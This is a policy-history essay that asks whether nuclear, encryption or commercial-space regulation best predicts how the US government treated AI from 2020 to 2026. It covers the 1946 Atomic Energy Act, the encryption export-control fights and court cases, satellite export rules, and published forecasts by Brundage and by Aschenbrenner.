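# Encryption, commercial space and nuclear technology as precedents for how governments treated AI, 2020 to 2026

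## What the nuclear, encryption and space precedents each predict

People who forecast how governments will treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from nuclear technology. After the Second World War, the United States took ownership of nuclear material and made nuclear knowledge secret by law. Forecasters who follow this precedent expect the leading AI companies to end up inside the state, or close to it. Two other American precedents may fit better. For decades, export law treated encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, as a munition. Encryption is now an ordinary part of commercial software. In commercial space, private firms build and fly the rockets and satellites, and the government controls them through launch licences and export rules.

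The US government made enough decisions about AI between 2020 and 2026 to test these analogies. The comparison is mainly American because all three precedents and most leading AI developers come from the United States.

In the AI case, the thing to control is the frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Developers train one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Those numbers, called the model weights, make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can copy them as a file. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access over the internet, so that customers use the model without having the weights. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A regulator can order a company to shut down a hosted service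 but can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

### The nuclear monopoly of 1946

Congress created the nuclear monopoly a year after Hiroshima with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which moved the wartime bomb project from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act's central rule gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium, and anything else it judged able to release substantial energy through a chain reaction. A private person could hold such material with the Commission's permission but could not own it, and Congress promised compensation to anyone whose property it took. The Commission also became the only lawful owner of the plants that produced the material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.

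Private firms could still run the Commission's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspection, and they could do research, which Congress told the Commission to support. Uranium ore could also remain privately owned, but moving more than trivial amounts of it after mining required a licence. But firms could not decide on their own to build a business on atomic energy. Every civilian use except research and medical therapy needed a licence, and the Commission could not issue one until it had reported to Congress on the likely social, political, economic and international effects of that use and Congress had then been in session for ninety days.

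The rule about information was stranger than the rule about property because it made data secret by default, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission had decided it could safely publish. Read literally, this makes a new method of separating isotopes secret as soon as anyone works it out, regardless of who paid for the work. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States faced up to twenty years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if a jury recommended it. The Act also revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and it gave inventors sixty days to report new ones.

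The secrecy rules also applied to allies. The Commission could not exchange information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that the rules cut off Britain and Canada, even though both had contributed technology and people to the wartime project.

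Congress later loosened this arrangement. In October 1951 it passed *Public Law 235*, which allowed certain restricted data to be shared with other nations, subject to restrictions and a determination by the President. It then substantially rewrote the Act in 1954, as the National Academies note in *The McMahon Act*, an appendix named after the 1946 law's sponsor, and private companies went on to build and run nuclear power stations under licence. So "the nuclear precedent" for AI can mean either the government monopoly of 1946 or the later regime of private reactors and federal licences, which looks much more like commercial space.

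### The two export lists

The US government has regulated encryption and satellites mostly through export controls, which rely on two main lists. The State Department keeps the Munitions List, whose items fall under the strict International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, whose items fall under the milder Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), State licenses munitions, while Commerce licenses some defence articles and all dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military applications. Nuclear exports are mostly controlled separately. *Part 734*, the BIS rule on the scope of the EAR, leaves reactor equipment to the Nuclear Regulatory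 Commission and the technology for producing nuclear material to the Department of Energy.

An export licence is the government's permission for a particular export. Nearly everything in the United States falls under the EAR, but whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. BIS usually sets these requirements by published rule. It can also notify one company by letter, known as an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for named items, without publishing a rule.

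The EAR apply to American goods and technology even after they leave the United States. They also cover a foreign-made product if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for the few destinations under the tightest restrictions. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough. The EAR also cover certain products made abroad with specified American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

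The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published information and software, along with the results of fundamental research. An author can therefore remove most knowledge from control by publishing it, whereas the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept restricted data secret until an agency released it. Encryption is still treated differently because it was once controlled as a munition. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code on a disk is covered unless it is publicly released and meets certain conditions.

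When a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export, called a deemed export. The company may therefore need a licence to let its own employee read a document. The bureau's guidance page *Deemed exports* exempts permanent residents and naturalized citizens. The definition in the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export* covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a machine runs. It is not obvious which of these a file of model weights resembles.

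The two sets of rules also count nationality differently, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An engineer working in California on a visa might have been born an Iranian citizen and later become a Canadian one. If her employer shows her technical data controlled by the ITAR, the law treats it as an export to both countries. Under the EAR, only her most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, so the release is an export to Canada alone. In an industry that hires internationally, moving an item from one list to the other can therefore affect who may work on a project.

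A persistent objection to export controls is foreign availability, the possibility that buyers can get comparable technology from suppliers outside the controlling country. Fergusson and colleagues told Congress that when foreign sources exist, a control may fail to keep the technology from its target and also costs American firms the sale. They also explained that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, already in force when frontier models arrived, gave the President authority without an expiry date over dual-use exports and required a process for placing new controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies. A president could therefore restrict AI exports without a new law, but no counterpart to the 1946 Act authorized government ownership of AI laboratories.

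### Six questions, and how to score the answers

An analogy between AI and nuclear weapons or encryption supports a prediction only if it specifies how the two technologies are alike. The table breaks each analogy into six questions and gives the answer each history suggests for AI.

| Question | Nuclear monopoly | Encryption | Commercial space |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership:** who owns frontier models and the computers that train them? | The state, with firms as its contractors | Private firms and individuals | Private firms |
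| **Secrecy:** does the law make technical knowledge secret by default? | Yes, until an agency releases it | No | No, though export rules limit what firms may tell foreigners |
| **Export rules:** who abroad may have the technology? | Nobody, allies included | Few at first, under munitions rules; almost anyone once foreign rivals offer the same | Licensed buyers, under rules that move between the strict list and the mild one |
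| **Open publication:** may a developer publish its work for all to copy? | No | Yes, after the government tries to prevent it and gives way | No clear prediction |
| **Permission before release:** does a firm need approval before it offers the product at home? | Yes, and the default answer is no | No | Yes, and a firm that meets the conditions can expect approval |
| **The state as buyer:** how much does government demand matter? | The state directs production and takes the main product | Little; it is one customer among many | A great deal; its contracts help to carry the industry |

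The commercial space precedent predicts that AI firms would need government permission, because a private firm must obtain a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration before it launches or returns a spacecraft.

The nuclear precedent makes the boldest prediction, state ownership, because one private company owning the country's most capable model is enough to refute it. Its predictions of default secrecy and refusal to share with allies are nearly as easy to refute. The encryption precedent's riskiest prediction is that developers will not need permission before release. One binding rule requiring approval before they sell a model at home would contradict it and support the space precedent.

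Other entries are much safer predictions, so their success is little evidence for a precedent. Encryption and space both predict private ownership, which is normal in American industry. The government buys something from almost every sector, so on the last question only the size and influence of its purchases can distinguish the precedents. The export row has a more serious problem. Encryption went from strict control to near-freedom, so a strict AI rule could be matched to the early phase and a lax one to the late phase, and neither would count against the precedent. The encryption prediction is testable only if it specifies that controls will fall after comparable products appear abroad, and not before. The space prediction needs a similar limit. It fits both tightening and loosening, so only a flat ban or the end of licensing would count against it.

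Each AI case then gets one of three verdicts for each precedent: a hit if the government did what that column predicts, a miss if it did something incompatible, and no prediction if the precedent does not cover the case or would fit either outcome. If Washington required every developer to get a licence before selling a new model to Americans, for example, that would be a hit on permission for space and a miss for encryption. For the nuclear monopoly it would be a hit on permission but a miss on ownership, because a private firm would hold the licence and the model.

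The weakness of this procedure is that the table was compiled in 2026, when the outcomes were already known, so hindsight could have influenced its entries in many ways. For instance, using the 1946 Act rather than its 1954 successor makes the nuclear precedent's predictions bolder and easier to refute. That choice is defensible, because forecasters who invoke nuclear history mostly have in mind the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb) and its aftermath, but a defender of the analogy could fairly object. The six answers are also not independent, since a state that owned the laboratories would hardly need to license them. A count of correct predictions is therefore a rough guide. Forecasts written before the events are better evidence, though there are few of them and they are less precise than one would like.

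### What forecasters wrote in 2018 and 2024

The encryption analogy has the longest record. It appears in an appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report that came out of an Oxford workshop. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of its rival Anthropic. The appendix lists four similarities between AI and cryptography: both run on general-purpose hardware, are immaterial, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It concludes that "the default control measures for AI might be similar" to those historically applied to cryptography, but warns that this "may well be a path we should avoid", or at least take very cautiously.

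This forecast is weak because "might" is compatible with either outcome, and cryptography had by then been both regulated as a munition and left almost unrestricted. The passage seems to mean the restrictive phase, since it gives export controls on cryptography and network security tools as an example of poor regulation. Brundage and colleagues were firmer in the main text, where they expected governments and developers to increasingly limit access to powerful AI as its dual-use nature became apparent, possibly after a significant attack or scandal. They doubted that limits on the spread of code could fully succeed, because compliance would be imperfect and well-funded actors could steal what they wanted. Of the four comparisons, the one about hardware has held up worst. Developers now train frontier models on very large clusters of specialized chips, and a government can stop chips at a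 border, which it could never do with an algorithm.

The best-known nuclear forecast came six years later, in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) called the 165-page series useful but noted how much of it rested on speculation and projection. The essays are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do the cognitive work that people do, and the superintelligence he expected to follow soon after. He wrote that by 2027 or 2028 "we'll get some form of government AGI project". He stressed that he was describing what would happen, not recommending it, although he also argued that there was no other acceptable way.

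He expects AGI to prove "more like nukes than the internet" because of its importance to security. If superintelligence decides military balances, then a lead of a few months matters enormously, foreign spies will try to steal the weights, and no start-up can keep them out. A private chief executive in command of such a system would hold something like a nuclear arsenal. He expects officials to be slow to see this, as they were with uranium, when the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research and the government lost at least a year. But he predicts that Washington will act all at once after frightening demonstrations, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons or that breaks into critical systems unaided.

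Aschenbrenner's detailed account follows the nuclear precedent less closely than the slogan suggests. He wrote that the project might be nationalized outright but need not be. He expected something closer to the Defense Department's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between AI laboratories, cloud providers and the government, which the laboratories would join more or less voluntarily. In a footnote he conceded that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. He expected secrecy close to that of 1946, with a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site under extreme vetting and constant monitoring. He thought open-weight models would survive but trail the leaders by a couple of years.

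His forecast matches the table's nuclear monopoly on two points, secrecy and state command of the work, but he hedges on ownership. He expected the project in 2027 or 2028, so a record that ends in 2026 cannot refute the forecast and can only show whether the government was moving towards such a project. His intermediate marker, a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and open talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI, is hard to score because it describes a mood rather than a government decision.

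In July 2024, some critics accepted nearly all of Aschenbrenner's premises about investment, capability and military importance, but denied that a Manhattan Project followed from them. The same premises hold for electricity. It spread fast, and no modern army can fight without it, but the government never took it over and mostly just buys it. Steel, explosives and computing have similar histories. Armed forces usually rely on an open industrial base and keep secret only the last few steps, in which ordinary inputs become a particular bomber or submarine. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees almost the whole production chain.

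If a frontier model is a complete weapon when it leaves the data centre, or a general capable of commanding one, the state has every reason to lock it up. If it is more like electricity, which needs other equipment and private knowledge before it has any military use, the state can guard those instead of the model. In support of the comparison with electricity, the critics cited Aschenbrenner's own figures for GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023. By itself, GPT-4 solved about 2 percent of the problems in a test of real software engineering, and with another company's software built around it, between 14 and 23 percent. The immediate counter-argument was that a foreign rival who obtained the weights could build such software too. The comparison also weakens as models become able to do more without help.

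Another reply in 2024 called the middle position "soft nationalization", meaning growing government control over AI laboratories without government ownership. The reasoning was partly that the companies involved were too large to buy or seize easily. The leading laboratories belonged to, or depended on, companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, and Nvidia, which supplied most of the chips, was worth about three trillion. Buying or seizing such firms would meet fierce legal and political resistance and might damage the American lead it was meant to protect. On this view, officials could get most of what they wanted with lighter instruments, and would use heavier ones as their worries about national security grew. The instruments included reporting duties, resident inspectors, defence contracts, checks on customers, approval before large training runs, seats on company boards and,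 among the heaviest, a government agency as the only distributor.

This forecast is the easiest of the four to believe and the hardest to disprove, because almost any federal action short of a takeover can be counted as one more step. It would be wrong if outright state ownership came before the lighter measures had failed, or if the federal government loosened its control over AI companies for a long period while the models kept getting stronger.

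## Encryption: from munition to ordinary software

Before the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was almost entirely a government activity. According to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, the Defense Department made and used encryption equipment, and hardly anyone else had a reason to want it. Computer networks gave businesses a reason. A bank that sends payment orders over a telephone line has to keep them private, and the receiving bank has to know who sent them.

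The obstacle was that both ends of an encrypted conversation needed the same secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely in advance. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way round this in 1976, called public-key cryptography. Each user has two mathematically linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Two strangers can therefore set up a secure connection, which online shopping depends on.

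### The NSA and the first academic cryptographers

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and good ciphers in foreign hands would make that harder. The agency had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule, so a mathematician who invented a cipher could in principle publish it like any other result.

Vermeer recounts that NSA officials first tried to get the National Science Foundation, which had funded the inventors of public-key cryptography, to stop funding such research, but failed. They then turned to the ITAR, under which a talk about ciphers to an audience that included foreigners could count as exporting arms. The NSA notified the IEEE, an engineers' society, that a symposium on cryptography would violate the ITAR. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

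In 1979 the NSA discussed the problem in public for the first time. Working with the Foundation and the American Council on Education, it got researchers to agree that some national security review of their work was legitimate, within limits. Vermeer considers this cooperation a success and blames the later breakdown partly on officials who stopped consulting people outside government. He is probably right, but the 1979 agreement also required little sacrifice because few people yet sold encryption for a living.

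### What a limit on key length does

For most of the next two decades, the State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List. Its reviewers did not let firms export products whose keys were too long, unless the government had another way to obtain the keys.

An encryption key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who knows no shortcut can try every key, and on average will find the right one after testing about half of them. The figures in the table are for a machine assumed to test a billion keys a second.

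| Key length | Possible keys | Time for one machine to try them all | Time for a thousand machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | About 1 second |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years | 7 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years | About 10¹⁹ years |

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. That is enough to stop a competitor with one such machine, but not an intelligence agency with a roomful of them. At 128 bits, neither can feasibly try every key. Officials who wanted messages to be readable by the NSA but not by thieves had only a narrow range of key lengths to choose from, and that range shifted every time computers got faster.

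These figures apply to keys that both sides share. Public keys need to be much longer because an attacker can work backwards from the published key instead of guessing. A 512-bit public key is weak, even though it is far longer than a 56-bit shared key.

### Clipper and PGP

A short key allows the government to break the encryption, but so can anyone else with a fast enough computer. Key escrow was meant to avoid this problem. The user gets strong encryption, but a third party keeps a copy of the key and hands it over when an official shows legal authority. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed building escrow into telephones with the Clipper chip, an NSA design with 80-bit keys. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key.

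Use of the chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside government wanted it. A thief or corrupt official who got both halves of a key could listen in, and foreign companies had little reason to buy a telephone whose key the US government held.

Escrow survived the failure of Clipper because officials could offer easier exports in return for it. In December 1996 a notice in the Federal Register (1996), the government's journal of rules, allowed escrow products that met draft criteria to leave the Munitions List one at a time. The notice described this as an "initial step in liberalizing" encryption exports, but sellers would still need a Commerce Department licence to export the products to any country except Canada.

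Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wanted ordinary people to have strong encryption to which no one else held a key. In 1991 he released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that put public-key encryption on home computers. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible unlicensed export of a munition. They closed the case in 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had exported anything. The program stayed in circulation throughout, because investigating him did not remove the copies people already had.

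### The transfer of 1996

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton ordered new terms for civilian encryption and directed its transfer from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. In a memorandum that day, he gave as reasons the spread of encryption for legitimate private use and the market's importance to the American economy (Clinton, 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The transfer took effect on 30 December.

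The decision meant that nonmilitary encryption was formally no longer a munition, but the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) warns that it "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items". State kept control of military ciphers and military codebreaking equipment. Everything else moved to Commerce, under stricter conditions than Commerce applied to other software.

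*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), the executive order, set those conditions. It made export law's usual procedures for weighing foreign availability inapplicable to encryption. Clinton determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products "are or appear to be available" abroad. He also determined that the facts about foreign products could not go before the public or a judge without exposing classified information, so nobody outside government could check his reasoning. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products but did not have to act on them.

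Clinton also gave the Justice Department a vote on licence decisions, so that law enforcement had a say alongside the diplomats and the military. He directed officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", meaning what it does on a computer, rather than for any information a reader might get from it. This distinction was relevant to a constitutional argument already under way in California.

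The detailed rules came in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The bureau, which later became BIS, required a licence for every destination except Canada, and then offered ways out:

- Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could escape the special encryption controls after a single review, which might take as little as seven days.
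- Products with keys of up to 56 bits could go abroad for two years, if the exporter filed a plan to build or sell products with key recovery. The bureau checked progress against the plan every six months and could withdraw the permission.
- Products that already had key recovery could go almost anywhere, provided the bureau approved whoever held the keys.

"Key recovery" was a friendlier name for escrow. The bureau defined a recovery product as one that lets officials with legal authority read the data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The administration was allowing exports of 56-bit encryption, which a well-equipped agency could break anyway, in exchange for a commitment from industry to build this access into the next generation of products. *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called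 the approach dangerous and warned that it would set up global surveillance without privacy safeguards.

Publishing most software freed it from export control, but encryption software stayed controlled even after its author had made it public. A printed book of source code was exempt, but the same code on a disk was not, and the bureau reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan. Posting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could open counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep them out. Rules that were formally about foreign sales therefore also governed what an American professor could put on a home page.

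### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had noticed that the export rules covered ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output of fixed length that nobody can work back from. He thought the distinction absurd, because a hash function can be used to build a cipher, as Snuffle demonstrated. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

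Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need one for the code, his academic paper, and a set of instructions in ordinary English. He sued in February 1995, and that June the Department dropped the licence requirement for the paper. *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*, a legal comment published by FindLaw (1999), explains that the case was about free speech rather than the merits of the policy because judges almost never reviewed export decisions, and a constitutional claim was about the only way to get one into court.

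The district court sided with Bernstein three times. In April 1996 it held that source code is speech, and in December it held that the ITAR licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts presume that such requirements violate the First Amendment. But Clinton had just ordered encryption moved to Commerce, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well. He won again in August 1997, but the judge suspended her order while the government appealed.

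The appeal produced the best-known ruling in this history, the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine, though it did not seriously deny that cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other. Two of the three judges rejected this argument. They reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it. They also disagreed that a small amount of practical function removes the protection that expression would otherwise have.

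The majority found that source code was speech, then examined the licensing rules. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test. They had 90 days to decide, but that limit no longer applied if they referred the case to the President. Applicants who were refused could not challenge the decision in court. The majority therefore held the rules unconstitutional as applied to source code.

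The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the form that a machine runs, so the ruling did not address anything resembling a file of model weights. They also did not decide whether the government may block publication of code that would directly and immediately endanger the country, because the government had not made that argument. According to a summary by the Internet Library, Judge Bright, who cast the second vote for the ruling, saw merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

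The Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case history, records that the government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. The court agreed in September 1999 and withdrew the May opinion, less than five months after issuing it. Before the rehearing, the government changed the regulations, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district judge. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In 2003 the same judge, who had ruled for him three times, found that he had no standing to sue. EFF, a digital rights group, describes the case as one in which the appeals court found source code to be protected speech and the regulations unconstitutional, but the court made those findings in the opinion it later withdrew.

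Peter Junger's case ended with a judgment that did survive. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, but the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, including its encryption code, but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained controlled software. A district judge upheld the controls, ruling that encryption source code was not expressive enough to deserve protection.

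In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed the district court. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It also held that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the regulation will reduce it. The court did not decide whether encryption controls met this test, and sent the case back for the district judge to consider under the new regulations.

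So neither case left a standing judgment against the controls. Junger established, for one federal circuit, that source code is protected speech but that the protection is not absolute.

### The rule of January 2000

The 1996 arrangement was meant to last until the end of 1998, and by then the administration was loosening it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Correction to Encryption Items* (1999), an interim rule of 31 December 1998 carried out a policy of streamlining encryption exports, announced that September. The bureau also made special allowances for banks, health services and online merchants. In December 1998, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to release mass-market encryption of up to 64 bits from these controls.

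The White House announced a broader change on 16 September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into force on 14 January 2000. American firms could now sell encryption with keys of any length to private customers in nearly every country, after a technical review. They no longer had to promise key recovery in return. If the bureau did not object within 30 days of receiving a complete request, the firm could ship to those customers.

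Firms could sell to foreign governments too if the product was "retail", which roughly meant that it was widely available and needed little help from the seller. Other sales to governments still required a licence. American companies could share encryption technology with foreign employees in the United States without a review, which removed a deemed-export problem that had affected ordinary hiring.

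Open-source programmers got the most generous terms. Four years earlier, officials had treated publishing encryption source code as something close to arms dealing. Now programmers could publish it without any review if they e-mailed the bureau its web address or a copy. The bureau also said that posting code for anyone to download would not by itself count as knowing about a forbidden export.

In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration issued a second rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items*. It ended the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and dropped the distinction between government and private buyers there.

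### What remained

Vermeer writes that the government largely dismantled the restrictions within a few years. This is true of most commercial sales, but encryption exports were still controlled. Under the January 2000 rule, the bureau still had to classify many products before export, and exporters of some products had to report their shipments afterwards. The ban on sales to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed in place.

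Encryption remains on the Commerce Control List under the same framework, but with lighter duties. Most exporters rely on a licence exception, a standing permission to export without an individual licence if they meet set conditions. Firms can now classify many ordinary products themselves, but BIS still reviews some of the more sensitive ones, and certain exporters still file reports. Embargoed destinations remain largely closed. The rules also still distinguish between a printed book and a disk, though less strictly than before.

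For most software companies, this is now a compliance task rather than a barrier. But it is still a form of control, and the government kept the legal powers to tighten the rules again. Encryption is therefore not a precedent for complete deregulation.

### Why the government gave way

The usual explanations are foreign competition, lost sales, expert advice and the courts. All of them had some effect, but the timing and the government's own documents suggest that some mattered more than others.

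Commercial demand seems to have mattered most. By the mid-1990s, banks, hospitals and online shops needed encryption to do business over the internet, and American companies wanted to sell it worldwide. Clinton cited encryption's civilian uses and the economic stakes when he moved it to the Commerce Department. Vermeer, drawing on the National Research Council's 1996 study of cryptography policy, reports some evidence that American software firms lost significant market share to foreign firms without the same restrictions. It is hard to know how much they lost, because companies lobbying for looser rules had reason to exaggerate, but the Council found that vendors felt at the mercy of the export regulators and had an incentive to keep their complaints quiet.

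Foreign availability affected policy slowly, through those lost sales. In the 1996 order, the government acknowledged rival products abroad but kept its controls. The historians Krige and Daniels point out that export controls work only if all producers of a technology comply. They also describe how a tighter Cold War body of American allies disbanded in 1994 and gave way to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar's members had such different agendas that it had little power over national trade policy. By January 2000, American companies worried that the European Union would let encryption move freely within its territory and to selected partners. The bureau promised that if this happened, it would make sure American exporters were not at a disadvantage.

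For new technologies, the encryption precedent suggests that comparable foreign products make controls more expensive but do not end them by themselves. The government may accept the expense for years.

The National Research Council concluded in its report that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages", and recommended that the government progressively relax export controls without abolishing them. Vermeer dates the beginning of the end of the controls to the report's publication. But the report did not settle the matter, because Clinton's order, with its override on foreign availability, came later the same year. The report probably made the restrictive position harder to defend, because critics could now cite the National Academies as well as companies with products to sell.

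The courts' influence is the hardest to judge. Vermeer credits legislation and First Amendment cases with weakening the government's ability to enforce the controls. But presidential decisions and agency rules loosened them, and no surviving judgment in Bernstein or Junger required this. The case for judicial influence rests on timing. When the government issued its new rule in January 2000, it was awaiting a rehearing in one case and a decision in the other. The rule gave special relief to people who published source code, as both plaintiffs wanted to do. The litigation may well explain why open-source authors got such good terms, but it explains much less about why a company could sell a closed-source commercial product with 128-bit keys, since neither appeals court had protected object code.

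### What the controls cost, and what they gained

The weak encryption itself did the most lasting damage. Designers wrote a weak "export-grade" option into common standards so that products could be sold abroad. Two computers setting up a secure connection would first agree on a method that both supported. An attacker sitting between them could sometimes trick them into choosing the export-grade option, even when both supported stronger encryption, and then break the short key. In 2015, fifteen years after the option was no longer needed, researchers showed that many websites and browsers were still open to this attack.

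Vermeer also links the practice to flaws revealed in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and emergency services in many countries. The flaws show the danger of weakening a product for some buyers, but American export policy is at most partly to blame, because a European body wrote the standard.

Vermeer reports that export limits also slowed the spread of strong encryption within the United States, although they never prohibited Americans from using it. A company that did not want to maintain two versions of its software had a reason to sell the weaker one to everybody. He adds that the dispute left lasting distrust of the government, and of the NSA in particular. That distrust made it harder for the agency and the companies to cooperate later.

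The counterargument is that the controls were worth having even if they could not last. Krige and Daniels write that American export controls from the 1970s onward mainly aimed to keep at least a one-generation lead over rivals. By that standard, a control can succeed even if some technology gets through. Vermeer, though otherwise critical of the policy, thinks it very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could still get it.

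Those two findings are compatible. An intelligence agency collects a great deal from people who use whatever software came with their computer, and the controls would have kept the encryption in that software weak or absent for longer. The controls did much less against a careful terrorist or foreign military, who could download PGP or buy a foreign product. For ordinary internet software the delay was perhaps five years, from the first secure web browsers in the mid-1990s to the 2000 rule. Only classified records could show how much intelligence the NSA collected in those years because of the controls.

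## Commercial satellites: export rules loosened, tightened and loosened again

Export control of commercial communications satellites moved to the Commerce Department in 1996, the year President Clinton ordered the same change for civilian encryption. Encryption stayed with Commerce, but Congress put satellites back on the Munitions List in 1999, and American makers exported them under the rules for arms for the next fifteen years.

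### How satellites came to the Commerce Department

The State Department took charge of the arms trade in 1935 and later treated early space technology as munitions, according to *Tilting at windmills?* (Burris, 2010), a master's thesis in law at McGill University. The reason is obvious for rockets, since one that can put a satellite into orbit is close in design to one that can carry a warhead to another continent. Satellites are harder to classify because the same camera in orbit can photograph farmland for a map company or an air base for an intelligence agency.

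A satellite counts as an export when it leaves for a foreign launch site, even if an American company owns it and will operate it. Export law therefore decided which countries' rockets American satellites could use. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the first relaxation to 1984, when President Reagan allowed launches on European rockets. Legislation in 1988 allowed Chinese rockets too. In 1990, after the killings in Tiananmen Square, Congress barred American satellites from Chinese rockets unless the president declared a launch to be in the national interest. Armed guards stayed with each satellite until it lifted off.

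According to Burris, some communications satellites moved to Commerce's list in 1992 and the rest followed in 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* describes how differently the two departments reviewed applications. Commerce considered trade as well as security, worked from published regulations and had 90 days to act. State looked mainly at security and foreign policy, had no deadline and assigned fewer people to the work. Commerce also presumed it would approve satellite exports, and once a company had its licence, foreign nationals could work on the exported hardware without further licences. A launch in China still needed a presidential waiver.

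### Two failed launches and a scandal

In 1995 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite for Hughes, an American company. Another failed in 1996 while carrying Intelsat 708, built by the American firm Space Systems Loral. An insurance broker then told the Chinese launch company that it would not insure any more launches until the company reported on the cause. The launch company set up a review committee and invited experts from Loral, Hughes, Intelsat and several other Western firms. Hoffner notes that no US government officials were among those invited.

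Explaining why a rocket failed helps its builder make the next one more reliable, and China's space rockets were closely related to its missiles. Hughes and Loral had licences to export satellites, but not data about the rocket. Burris writes only that the technology they passed on may have improved China's intercontinental missiles. The US government later fined both companies heavily.

Several members of Congress blamed the looser satellite rules. Their argument about licences is weak, because the help that caused concern was with the rocket, and the Hughes failure happened before the 1996 transfer. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2001) records that some critics thought the Clinton administration had relaxed its monitoring of satellites as well as its export controls. The complaint about monitoring is more convincing, because a government monitor at the review committee's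 meetings might have stopped the conversation.

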